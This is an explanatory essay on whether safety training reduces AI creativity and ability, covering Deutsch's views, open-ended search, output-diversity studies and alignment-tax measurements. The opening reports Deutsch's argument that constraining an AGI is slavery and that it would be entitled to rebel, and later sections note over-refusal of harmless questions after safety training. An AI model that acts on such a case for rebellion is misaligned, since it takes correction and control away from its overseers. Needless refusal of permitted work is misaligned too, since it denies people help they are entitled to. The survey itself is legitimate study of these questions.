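Deutsch thinks constraining an AGI would also be wrong, because he considers anything that can create new explanations a person. In the 2012 essay, he says that treating AGIs like other computer programs would be "brainwashing, slavery and tyranny". In the 2019 chapter, he compares building an AGI that cannot help playing chess to raising a child without the mental capacity to choose a path in life, and says such a person would be entitled to rebel. Wiener had also compared obedient machines to slaves, but to warn about losing control.

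Either the moral claim or the claim about ability could be true without the other. Slavery would be wrong even if slaves were as inventive as free people. A rule could also make a program less creative without wronging anyone, if the program is not a person. Deutsch says that narrowing the "thoughts" of present-day AI does it no harm.

Deutsch draws his evidence about ability from prehistory, when people who could think invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years. He thinks their cultures trained children to dread any new behaviour, until they could no longer deviate from tradition. If he is right, a prohibition on all novelty can disable a creative mind. But the open societies he admires have thousands of laws, and he does not suggest that these laws prevent discoveries.

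Deutsch also makes two predictions that are hard to reconcile. He writes that creativity forced into a "monomaniacal channel" becomes worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, which he finds reassuring because it would weaken an enslaved AGI used as a weapon. He also expects some enslaved AGIs to rebel sooner or later. Both could be true if a constrained AGI kept enough creativity to escape, but then it could also do a great deal of inventive work for its owners.

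### Creativity and control in open-ended search

Computer scientists face a more practical version of the problem in open-ended search, a process, often modelled on biological evolution, that keeps producing new things without a fixed target. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe a "fundamental tension between creativity and control" in such systems. In ordinary machine learning, the designer states an objective and an algorithm adjusts the system to meet it, whereas the designer of an open-ended search sets only the conditions under which things develop and has much less influence over the results.

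Ecoffet and colleagues ask readers to imagine two societies developing the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may share. The second society seems likely to progress much more slowly, but the first may publish a better way to make biological weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues do not know how to get most of the benefit of freedom with little of the risk.

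Ecoffet and colleagues rely mainly on the example of biological evolution, which raises a difficulty for Deutsch. Evolution has always selected for survival and reproduction, not for intelligence or creativity as such, yet it produced people who have both. So a mind can be creative even if the process that made it had a fixed criterion. But people did not adopt that criterion as their own aim, as their use of birth control shows. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth came from this departure. Much safety research tries to prevent such departures in AI. If evolution is a guide, training on rewards can produce creative systems, but those systems may pursue goals that the training did not reward.

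The evidence on controlling such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in 30 generations, while the cane toads released in Australia damaged its ecology and did nothing about the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a small experiment to measure how many discoveries a safety rule prevents. Researchers would run a search for as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall, then run the same search without that rule and compare the results.

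Four years later, a team at Google DeepMind took a more optimistic view. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system by its effect on an observer who watches its products and tries to predict later ones. Let *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting product *T* after seeing the first *t* products. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

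- *Novelty*: for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with *ℓ*(*t*, *T*′) > *ℓ*(*t*, *T*). An observer who stops learning will keep meeting products that are harder to predict.
- *Learnability*: whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, *ℓ*(*t*′, *T*) < *ℓ*(*t*, *T*). An observer who has seen more predicts better.

Random television static fails the first condition, because a viewer who has learnt that it is static has nothing more to learn. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels fails the second, because earlier channels give no clue to the next.

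Learnability brings one kind of safety into the definition of open-endedness, because a system whose discoveries became too complex for people to follow would no longer be open-ended from a human point of view. Hughes and colleagues draw on Deutsch and agree that a superhuman AI would have to create, refute and refine its own explanations. But they conclude that researchers should pursue safety and open-endedness together, because people could make little use of a system they could neither understand nor steer. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system towards an objective without making it less open-ended.

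One example from Hughes and colleagues also counts against the idea that a fixed goal prevents novelty. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, trained by playing itself under fixed rules with the fixed aim of winning. It kept finding strategies that surprised experts, who improved by studying them. Hughes and colleagues say the rules of the game made this search tractable. They also call AlphaGo narrow, so Deutsch could treat it as another chess program.

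In *Position*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) draw a more cautious lesson from the same definition. They want safety work done before open-ended agents are deployed, and describe a trilemma between safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, an AI agent that reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days. Its public collection of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, and a security audit of the collection found 512 vulnerabilities.

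OpenClaw's growth shows that developers can add abilities faster than they secure them, but not that a more secure collection would have contained fewer original skills. The trilemma itself allows a system to be both safe and inventive if it works slowly. Sheth and colleagues also infer from the novelty condition that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable, which makes harm harder to anticipate. But a system that endlessly produced surprising poems would meet the definition without harming anyone, so the danger depends on what a system makes and what it can do with its output.

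### Whether training narrows a model's output

Language models allow a more direct test. Gwern Branwen's overview *Generative AI mode collapse* says that RLHF and similar methods cause a severe loss of diversity or creativity that "cripples creative uses like creative writing". Researchers usually measure the loss by giving a model the same prompt many times and comparing the answers.

In an early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) examined each stage of training. They compared models trained only to imitate example summaries with models that had also gone through reinforcement learning. The models with reinforcement learning wrote less varied summaries, both of the same text and across different texts.

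Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) later studied where models lose this variety in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate stages. They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version learns to reason at length before answering, while Instruct answers directly. Both first imitate example answers, then learn from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally receive rewards, mainly for answers that a computer can check. The RL-Zero versions go straight from pretraining to rewards.

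| Version | Change from imitation | Change from answer pairs | Change from rewards | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Stage omitted | Stage omitted | −7 | 93% |

*Changes are percentages of the pretrained model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.*

The largest loss of variety came when Think imitated about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models. If imposed rewards were the cause, RL-Zero should have lost the most. Rewards can still narrow a model sharply on particular tasks. On a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct lost variety equal to 37 per cent of the pretrained model's during the reward stage. RL-Zero also improved much less than the other versions, solving 50 to 61 per cent of those problems at the first attempt, against 93 per cent for Think. Part of its advantage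 in variety may therefore come from having changed less.

Other experiments trace the loss of variety to a different stage of training. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) tested models on 60 problems from a competition for school students and found that training by imitation increased the variety of their word choices, while reinforcement learning reduced it. The model trained with reinforcement learning also left more problems unsolved after repeated attempts than the one trained by imitation. Neither stage always causes the loss, and the result seems to depend on the training data, the task and how variety is measured.

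### When variety matters

Less variety in a model's answers can mean less ability. Suppose one model has an even chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50 per cent on first attempts. After 16 attempts, the first model has solved nearly all the problems, while the second has still solved only half.

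*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found a milder case of this by comparing versions of one model from different points in its imitation training. On a set of mathematics problems, the version trained longest solved 15.8 per cent at the first attempt, and a moderately trained version solved 15.2 per cent. With repeated attempts, the longest-trained version solved 27.0 per cent and the moderately trained one 30.5 per cent. Longer training had made the model a little more reliable but less able to find a second approach when the first one failed.

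But variety includes mistakes, and losing those does no harm, so Karouzos and colleagues calculated how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. On one set of programming problems it was under 10 per cent, so nearly all the lost variety consisted of errors. On mathematics problems it was about 60 per cent, and on a test of following precise instructions 83 per cent. In creative writing, Think and Instruct lost 63 per cent of their variety, yet other language models used as judges chose their stories over the pretrained model's more than 97 per cent of the time. This trade benefits a reader who wants one good story but may not benefit someone who wants twenty different ideas.

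*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured useful variety, meaning variety among outputs that met a standard of quality. The study gave Llama models 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts. Programs had to run without errors, and two programs counted as different only if they produced different results. Models trained on preferences produced more useful variety than pretrained models or models trained only by imitation.

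Suppose a pretrained model and a preference-trained model each write 20 programs. The pretrained model writes 4 that work, all different. The preference-trained model writes 16 that work, but they amount to only 8 different programs. It repeats itself more but still produces twice as many different working programs. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in their programming tasks. Preference-trained models' working programs were less varied, but there were so many more of them that the number of different working programs rose.

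Developers can also recover some of the lost variety. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) changes the reward to encourage exploration. On questions unlike those used in training, three models trained this way gave more varied answers than models trained with ordinary RLHF, and GPT-4 rated their answers higher.

### Safety training or preference training in general

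None of these studies isolates the effect of safety training. Most of the narrowing they report appears in training for reasoning, style or general helpfulness. A fair test would compare two copies of a model trained on the same data, except that one was also trained on examples of refusing harmful requests.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025) examines what safety training does to answers about culture. Of 26 models, 15 refused sensitive questions more often than less sensitive ones. But when models answered the sensitive questions, their accuracy averaged about 0.66 after training, against 0.48 for pretrained models. That suggests the training made models refuse without erasing their knowledge. The comparison is imperfect, because a model can raise its average by declining questions it would have got wrong.

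*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) reports the result closest to Deutsch's fear. The researchers trained three models to favour one side of a disagreement about values, such as individual choice over loyalty to the group. They trained a separate copy for each side of six disagreements, twelve per model. They then described the opposite view to each copy and instructed it to answer according to that view.

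As training went on, the models got worse at following that instruction, even on subjects the training questions didn't cover. Refusals accounted for only a small share of the failures. In most cases, the model could no longer tell which of two answers expressed the view described. Training a system to hold one view had made it worse at recognising another, roughly as Deutsch would expect.

Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability, while the models mostly kept the values they had learned. A system can therefore favour one view and still understand its opposite, if its developers train it to do both. Dierking and colleagues used one-sided training to isolate the effect, and say that it does not represent how commercial models are trained, since their developers combine many objectives. Researchers measure separately whether safety training lowers models'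 scores on standard tests of ability.

### The mathematics of 2026

Deutsch uses "creativity" to mean the ability to create new explanations, and varied answers are only a rough sign of that ability. Unsolved problems in mathematics are a harder test. In 2019 Deutsch wrote that anyone who wanted to create an AGI would have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Developers have kept using this technique, for instance when they reward answers that a computer can check.

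On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If they all worked throughout, that is about a hundred years of work for a single agent. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

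The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute matters because a system shows less creativity in carrying out someone else's idea than in having the idea itself. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force, made with a great deal of help from AI, as Terence Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

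Further support for the case came in the same month as the Navier–Stokes result, when the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the startup's research system found the proof on the third day of a run.

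Deutsch could reply that solving a set problem differs from choosing one. People had stated these problems and decided what would count as a solution, so the search resembled chess with a far larger tree of moves. In his account, an AGI looks for a better goal, and it might have decided that another question about fluids was more interesting. Andrew Wiles chose to spend years on Fermat's Last Theorem, though he did not pose the problem himself.

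This reply preserves Deutsch's definition of an AGI but gives up much of his claim about rewards. A system searching for a long proof must invent intermediate statements, pursue the promising ones and abandon the rest, so it does a good deal of conjecture and criticism under a fixed final goal. Rewards did not stop this work from being creative, unless much of what mathematicians admire in one another's proofs is not creative either. The results also weigh against his prediction that a mind confined to one aim will be poor at overcoming unforeseen difficulties.

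Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026), a statement that sounds closer to Deutsch. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Deutsch also puts understanding first, but the medallists are defending the purpose of mathematics. They do not say that a system trained on rewards cannot be creative, or that it would do better with fewer safety rules.

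People can also come to understand a proof after it has been found. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, reports that human experts have gone through the conjecture's proof and understood it. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, the result was both novel and learnable.

Mathematicians could test Deutsch's reply by asking AI systems to propose problems of their own and mixing these with problems from people. Experts would then judge which problems are worth pursuing without knowing who wrote them. Deutsch might object, because he expects testing to be counterproductive in creating an AGI. But without a test like this, his claim that rewards prevent creativity rests mainly on his explanation of why prehistoric people invented so little.

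## The alignment tax: what safety training costs in measured ability

A language model can take the same tests before and after safety training, so researchers can measure whether the training made it worse at other work. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as

tax = score before safety training − score afterwards,

where both scores come from the same set of general tests. If the score rises from 60 to 62, the tax is −2, which some researchers call an alignment bonus and others count as a tax of zero. Leaving dangerous text out of pretraining falls outside the definition, because there is no earlier version of the model to compare.

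The definition counts points a model loses by refusing as well as points it loses by becoming less able. It also allows for the possibility that a model loses no points. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, defines the safety tax as a sacrifice of performance that safety training "will inevitably" bring, which assumes the point in dispute.

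### A worked example

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured one of the largest losses on record, using reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Their main model, s1.1-32B, has 32 billion adjustable weights. They trained one copy on 1,000 examples from DirectRefusal, a dataset they built in which every harmful question gets the same short thought and then a refusal. They trained another copy on 1,000 examples from SafeChain, in which the model reasons at length before it responds.

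| Test | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 13.3 | 30.0 |
| GPQA (doctoral-level science) | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 91.6 | 48.8 | 87.4 |
| Average of the three | 63.4 | 32.5 | 56.3 |
| Harmful answers to harmful questions | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |

*All figures are percentages.*

DirectRefusal lowered the model's score from 63.4 to 32.5, an alignment tax of 30.9 points, or 49 per cent of the original score. A model that loses half its score could fairly be called crippled. SafeChain lowered the score by 7.1 points, or 11 per cent, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions.

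The smaller loss is less certain than it looks because AIME24 has only 30 problems. Each one is worth 3.3 points on that test and 1.1 points in the average. The copy trained on SafeChain solved three fewer, which accounts for nearly half of its average loss.

### How a loss could arise

Fine-tuning changes weights that a model already uses for other work. If the training examples contain only refusals, nothing in them corrects a change that damages algebra. Suppose algebra works best when a certain weight is 1, and refusing works best when it is 3. Training on refusals alone moves the weight to 3 and damages algebra, which researchers call forgetting. The obvious precaution is to keep some of the old material in the training, but the weight then settles near 2, where neither skill works perfectly. In a larger model, refusing might depend on a different weight, and then both skills could work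 at their best.

A loss of ability could also come from the style of the training text. Developers often take their safety examples from another model, and training a model to imitate them pushes it away from its own way of reasoning. If so, rewriting the examples in the model's own words should help.

Finally, the model may pick up a habit of refusing. Anthropic's researchers observed in 2022 that a reply such as "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score well on harmful questions, and that it is easier to learn than being helpful. A model with this habit may also refuse mathematics problems. Its score would then fall even if its ability had not, and its developers would need to add harmless questions that it should answer to its training.

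Some evidence suggests that refusing and reasoning depend on different parts of a model. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) studied two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They switched off the tenth of early-layer attention heads (components that relate one part of a text to another) whose activity best indicated whether an answer to a reasoning problem was true. The models' internal states then barely distinguished true answers from false ones, but still distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones nearly every time. Hu and colleagues conclude that the safety training was shallow, since the models refused without reasoning about why. This is a weakness in the safety training, but the result also suggests that teaching a model to refuse need not disturb the parts it reasons with.

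### Early measurements, 2021 to 2023

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, examined the concern that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. They used a mild method, showing the model 14 sample conversations (about 4,600 words) before each task, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of writing Python programs, the small models did worse with the conversations, apparently because the extra text confused them. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better with the conversations than without them.

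The conversations slightly lowered the scores of models of all sizes on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but changes in the test's formatting affected the scores far more. None of the conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger measures might still reduce ability.

OpenAI found a clearer tax the next year when it used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model scored worse on two tests of reading comprehension, one of choosing sensible endings to passages, and one of translating French into English. To reduce these losses, OpenAI paired each update that rewarded answers people liked with one that rewarded predicting ordinary pretraining text. The losses shrank on every test, and the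 model overtook GPT-3 at choosing sensible endings but remained behind on reading comprehension and translation.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, penalising the model more heavily for any departure from its earlier behaviour. That made the model worse at pleasing people and never fully restored its reading comprehension. The result fits the forgetting explanation, because practising the old task helped more than limiting changes to the model's behaviour in general.

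People comparing answers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time, so a model can lose points on academic tests while becoming more useful. Such tests favour question answering and classification, which made up only about 18 per cent of what OpenAI's customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues still thought the tax was important, because developers may not adopt a safety method that makes their models less capable.

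InstructGPT's training aimed mainly at helpfulness. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) also trained Anthropic's models to avoid harm. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the models into harmful answers and marked the more harmful of two replies. After training, the smaller models scored lower on a wide range of language tests, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on every test except one of trivia. Programming scores followed the same pattern. Asked whether alignment training compromises capabilities, Bai and colleagues answered "an almost-categorical no" for large models.

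Bai and colleagues offered two reasons for the effect of size. Earlier research had found that large models forget less when they learn something new. In a footnote, they added that crowdworkers had been rating text written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the training material resembled what the largest models would write anyway. If that was the reason, the small models did worse because of the mismatched text rather than their size. The format of the multiple-choice tests also tended to favour large models. Bai and colleagues did not separate these effects, but they warned that anyone who studied only small models could draw the wrong conclusion about large ones.

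Their experiments also showed a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. RLHF uses a second model, called a preference model, which is trained to score answers as people would. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times its normal weight in training preference models, one with 13 million parameters became 7.4 per cent less accurate at judging helpfulness, while one with 52 billion became only 1.5 per cent less accurate.

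In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for a remedy that developers could apply after training. The survey on trustworthiness calls this the first comprehensive study of the tax and reports that it found losses in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF worked best. If a weight was 0.2 before and 0.6 after, an equal average sets it to 0.4.

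Lin and colleagues suggest that such a mixture works because the two versions rely on partly different clues, so a model that can use both sets is less likely to fail. If each clue misleads the model one time in five, independently of the other, both mislead it only one time in 25. According to the survey, a slight loss remained even after averaging.

Some later studies have disagreed with Bai and colleagues. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites work in which pretrained models beat their aligned versions on reasoning tests. It also cites findings that, after alignment, models' stated confidence was a worse guide to their accuracy and their answers were less varied, as the evidence on creativity showed.

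Training for helpfulness can also cause an alignment tax. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and following instructions fell by 5.35 points after it was trained on a full set of conversations rated for helpfulness. This training involved no safety rules, so a loss after alignment training is weak evidence against safety constraints unless researchers separate the effects of safety training from those of helpfulness training.

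### Large losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models revived the issue because learning to reason at length often makes a model less safe. On the harmful questions used by Huang and colleagues, the chat model behind s1.1-32B gave harmful answers 16.7 per cent of the time before reasoning training and 60.4 per cent of the time after it. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found a smaller effect without retraining. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, a model whose thinking can be turned on or off, and every size gave more unsafe answers with thinking on. Developers therefore have a reason to add safety training after reasoning training, the order that Huang and colleagues studied.

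Two other models with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on GPQA. After training on DirectRefusal, DeepSeek32B's score fell by 15.2 points and LIMO32B's by 14.6. After training on SafeChain, DeepSeek32B's score fell by only 1.0 point, or two of the test's 198 questions. Huang and colleagues suspect this loss was small because SafeChain's text came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled what DeepSeek32B would have written.

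SafeChain's effect on LIMO32B is harder to explain as a trade-off between safety and ability. The model lost 8.1 points on GPQA, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. Huang and colleagues call the trade-off seemingly unavoidable for this order of training, but the loss here looks more like damage from unsuitable training text than a result of making the model safer.

Huang and colleagues also used a simpler procedure than the one DeepSeek described for its own model, R1. They trained on safety examples alone, while DeepSeek's final stage trained R1 for helpfulness and harmlessness and continued to improve its reasoning.

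### Rewriting the safety examples

A year later, in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether mismatched text causes the loss. Their method, DGR, had the model they were about to train rephrase every safety example in its own words. They used the original example if the rephrasing ran past 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or commented on the task instead of doing it.

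Most of their experiments used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the worked example. Before safety training it averaged 57.8 per cent on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge. The table shows its average after training on three safety datasets, each in its original wording and in a rewritten version.

| Safety dataset | Original wording | Rewritten | Share of the loss recovered |
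|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% |

The rewritten examples made the model nearly as safe as the originals did. On three tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks, its average rate of safe answers rose from 38.3 per cent before training to at least 96 per cent with every rewritten dataset. The method also worked on s1.1-32B, where DirectRefusal cut the average ability score from 68.4 to 47.0 and rewriting brought it back to 60.1, recovering 61 per cent of the loss.

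Xie and colleagues then trained the model on increasing numbers of unaltered examples. As the number grew, the model's answers to mathematics problems became less like its original answers, and its accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 per cent. When they kept the number of examples at 600 and raised the rewritten share from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 per cent. The second experiment is the stronger evidence because only the wording of the examples changed.

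Besides changing how well the text matches the model, rewriting probably makes formulaic examples more varied. DirectRefusal repeats one fixed thought, and R1-ACT puts every example through the same three steps. STAR-1, whose examples reason from written policies, gained far less from rewriting. Part of the recovery may therefore come from breaking up a formula that the model would otherwise learn to repeat.

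Some of the missing points may be refusals. Xie and colleagues found that the trained models relied heavily on stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question", and they give this as the reason the models' answers to mathematics problems shared so few words with the original ones. After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B fell from 81.4 to 10.2 per cent on MATH500, and counting its refusals would help to show how much of that drop was lost ability.

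The most striking result came from QLoRA, a lighter kind of training that leaves the original weights alone and adjusts a small number of added ones. With rewritten examples from DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B gave safe answers 98.7 per cent of the time and averaged 59.2 on the reasoning tests, slightly above its score before any safety training. With the original wording, the model barely changed and stayed as unsafe as before. Other teams should replicate this contrast before anyone relies on it, but it is a counterexample to the claim that safety training must lower a model's reasoning scores.

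Models may need very little safety training. Ten examples raised the average rate of safe answers from 38.3 per cent to between 88 and 98 per cent, depending on the dataset. Xie and colleagues infer that the model could already recognise harmful requests, and that training only made it use that ability. But the ten examples also made the models refuse many harmless questions.

The figures also show a loss that has nothing to do with safety. The chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 57.4 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in 14 fields. s1.1-7B, made by giving that model reasoning training, scored 28.7 per cent. Some of the fall may come from the testers' limit of 5,000 tokens, which can cut off a long chain of reasoning before the answer. Even a real loss of ability would not prove that learning mathematics is incompatible with general intelligence.

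### Protecting reasoning during safety training

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent the loss instead of repairing it. They trained a model on a mix of harmful requests, reasoning problems and harmless requests. Another model graded the answers to harmful requests on four points, including whether the reasoning recognised the danger and whether the final answer agreed with that reasoning.

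Their main safeguard acts on each training step. For every weight, training calculates a direction and size of change. Suppose a model has two weights. Reasoning practice would change them by (1, 1), and safety practice by (1, −3). Multiplying the matching entries and adding them gives

1 × 1 + (−3) × 1 = −2.

A negative total means the safety step would undo some of the reasoning step. *SAVeR²* replaces the safety step with the nearest step that makes the total zero, in this case (2, −2). If the total is zero or positive, it leaves the step unchanged. Sun and colleagues prove that this removes the conflict for very small steps. Real steps are larger, so some tax can remain, and the paper gives an upper limit for it that grows with the square of the step size. The proof covers only the kinds of reasoning problem included in the training.

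They tested the method on three reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by training smaller models to imitate R1. General ability is the average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge.

| Parameters | Ability before | Ability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94 | 47.39 | 30.98 | 82.66 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 64.82 | 44.03 | 92.80 |
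| 14 billion | 73.35 | 73.84 | 65.80 | 94.28 |

Two of the three averages rose and one fell by 0.7 points, but some individual scores fell further. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 6.0 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 3.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Sun and colleagues also trained the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29, while its score on a test of safe reasoning rose from 47.11 to 78.40. MMLU was the only test of general ability in that comparison, so it gives little evidence about the largest model's ability in mathematics or programming.

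Other safety methods in the same study lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 2.0 to 5.6 points. Sun and colleagues also trained a version without the safeguard, which scored 90.6 on MATH500 instead of 93.1 and 32.5 on LiveCodeBench instead of 33.7. The safeguard's benefit is modest, and much of the protection seems to come from avoiding training on refusals alone.

The extra reasoning practice could hide a loss caused by safety training. If reasoning practice adds 3 points and safety training removes 2, the finished model scores 1 point higher than the original and appears to have lost nothing. A stricter test would compare the finished model with a copy of the original given the same reasoning practice but no safety examples. The main tables compare the finished models with the originals, so they show that developers can make a model much safer and keep its scores, but not how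 high the scores would have been without the safety examples.

Latif and colleagues protect a model's abilities in a different way, with a penalty that pulls every weight back towards its original value during safety training. They make 30 slightly altered copies of the model, see which behave most safely, and move the weights towards those copies. With only 30 training prompts, the method made VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, much safer and preserved most of its accuracy in mathematics.

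### What the comparisons can show

The measured alignment tax varies so much between studies, even with the same model and training data, that no single number can represent it. Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal for the same number of rounds and at the same learning rate, but the model then scored 48.8 on MATH500 in one study and 74.4 in the other. Training on STAR-1 lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 17.1 points in Xie and colleagues' tests, but lowered a different model's score by only 4.0 points in Sun and colleagues' tests.

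Small differences in scores may be due to chance. For a model that answers about half the questions correctly, the standard error is roughly 3.5 points on GPQA's 198 questions and about 9 points on AIME24's 30 problems. The losses from DirectRefusal are far too large to explain this way, but a change of 1 or 2 points in an average of a few tests is hard to interpret. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models well.

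A more informative design changes only the safety examples. Hu and colleagues came close to this with Llama-2-7B, an older model. They fine-tuned one copy on general instructions and another on general instructions plus safety examples, then repeated the comparison with training data that spelled out the reasoning.

| Training data | General ability without safety examples | General ability with them | Successful attacks without | Successful attacks with |
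|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 45.29 | 43.77 | 39.71 | 25.99 |
| Answers with reasoning | 44.43 | 44.14 | 28.45 | 7.57 |

*All figures are percentages.*

Adding safety examples lowered the score by 1.5 points in the first pair and 0.3 in the second, where they were also far more effective against attacks. The pretrained model had scored only 17.80 on the same ability tests, so comparing it with the finished model would show a gain of about 26 points and hide this small loss. On this evidence, adding safety examples to a broad mixture reduces measured ability only slightly, and much less than finishing with a thousand identical refusals.

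Most of these studies used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, because outside researchers need open weights and can rarely afford to train anything larger. Bai and colleagues' warning about small models applies to these studies, though the losses at 32 billion parameters show that a badly chosen dataset can harm larger models too. Three to five tests of mathematics, science and programming also leave out much of general intelligence, such as planning a long project or learning an unfamiliar job.

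Leading laboratories could make the missing comparisons, since they have versions of their models from before and after each stage of training. Anthropic and OpenAI published such comparisons in 2021 and 2022, but few have appeared since for the strongest models. The public intermediate versions of Olmo 3 are a partial substitute. Latif and colleagues compared twelve versions of the model and found that safety did not improve steadily from one stage to the next. They cautioned that the training branches differ in both data and objectives, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of one kind of training.

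### Why safety and capability scores can rise together

More capable models often score better on safety tests than less capable ones, which seems to count against an alignment tax. *Safetywashing* (2024) found, across dozens of models, that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training. A test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, for instance, may measure knowledge as much as honesty. The paper's title refers to the risk that companies will present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety.

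This correlation counts against the idea that safety and intelligence are opposites, at least as the tests measure them. It does not show that safety training leaves ability intact, because *Safetywashing* compares different models with one another, and the alignment tax is the ability that a single model loses in safety training. Suppose that a small, a medium and a large model score 40, 60 and 80 on ability before safety training, and 38, 58 and 78 afterwards. If their safety scores are then 50, 70 and 90, the most capable model is also the safest, even though each model lost 2 points of ability.

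The same distinction applies to the top-ranked models of late 2026, which have all had safety training. Their scores rule out the strongest form of the claim, that such training keeps a model from reaching the highest level of ability yet achieved. But their developers also had the most computing power, the best data and the most practice in training models to reason, and any of these advantages could outweigh a modest loss of ability from safety training. A ranking cannot show what the same models would have scored without that training, because the companies have not released matching versions without it.

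## Refusals and the case for uncensored models

Anyone can notice a refusal, whereas detecting an alignment tax requires comparing test scores. By 2023 some developers were releasing "uncensored" versions of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. These versions answer most of the requests that the originals decline.

### Hartford's argument

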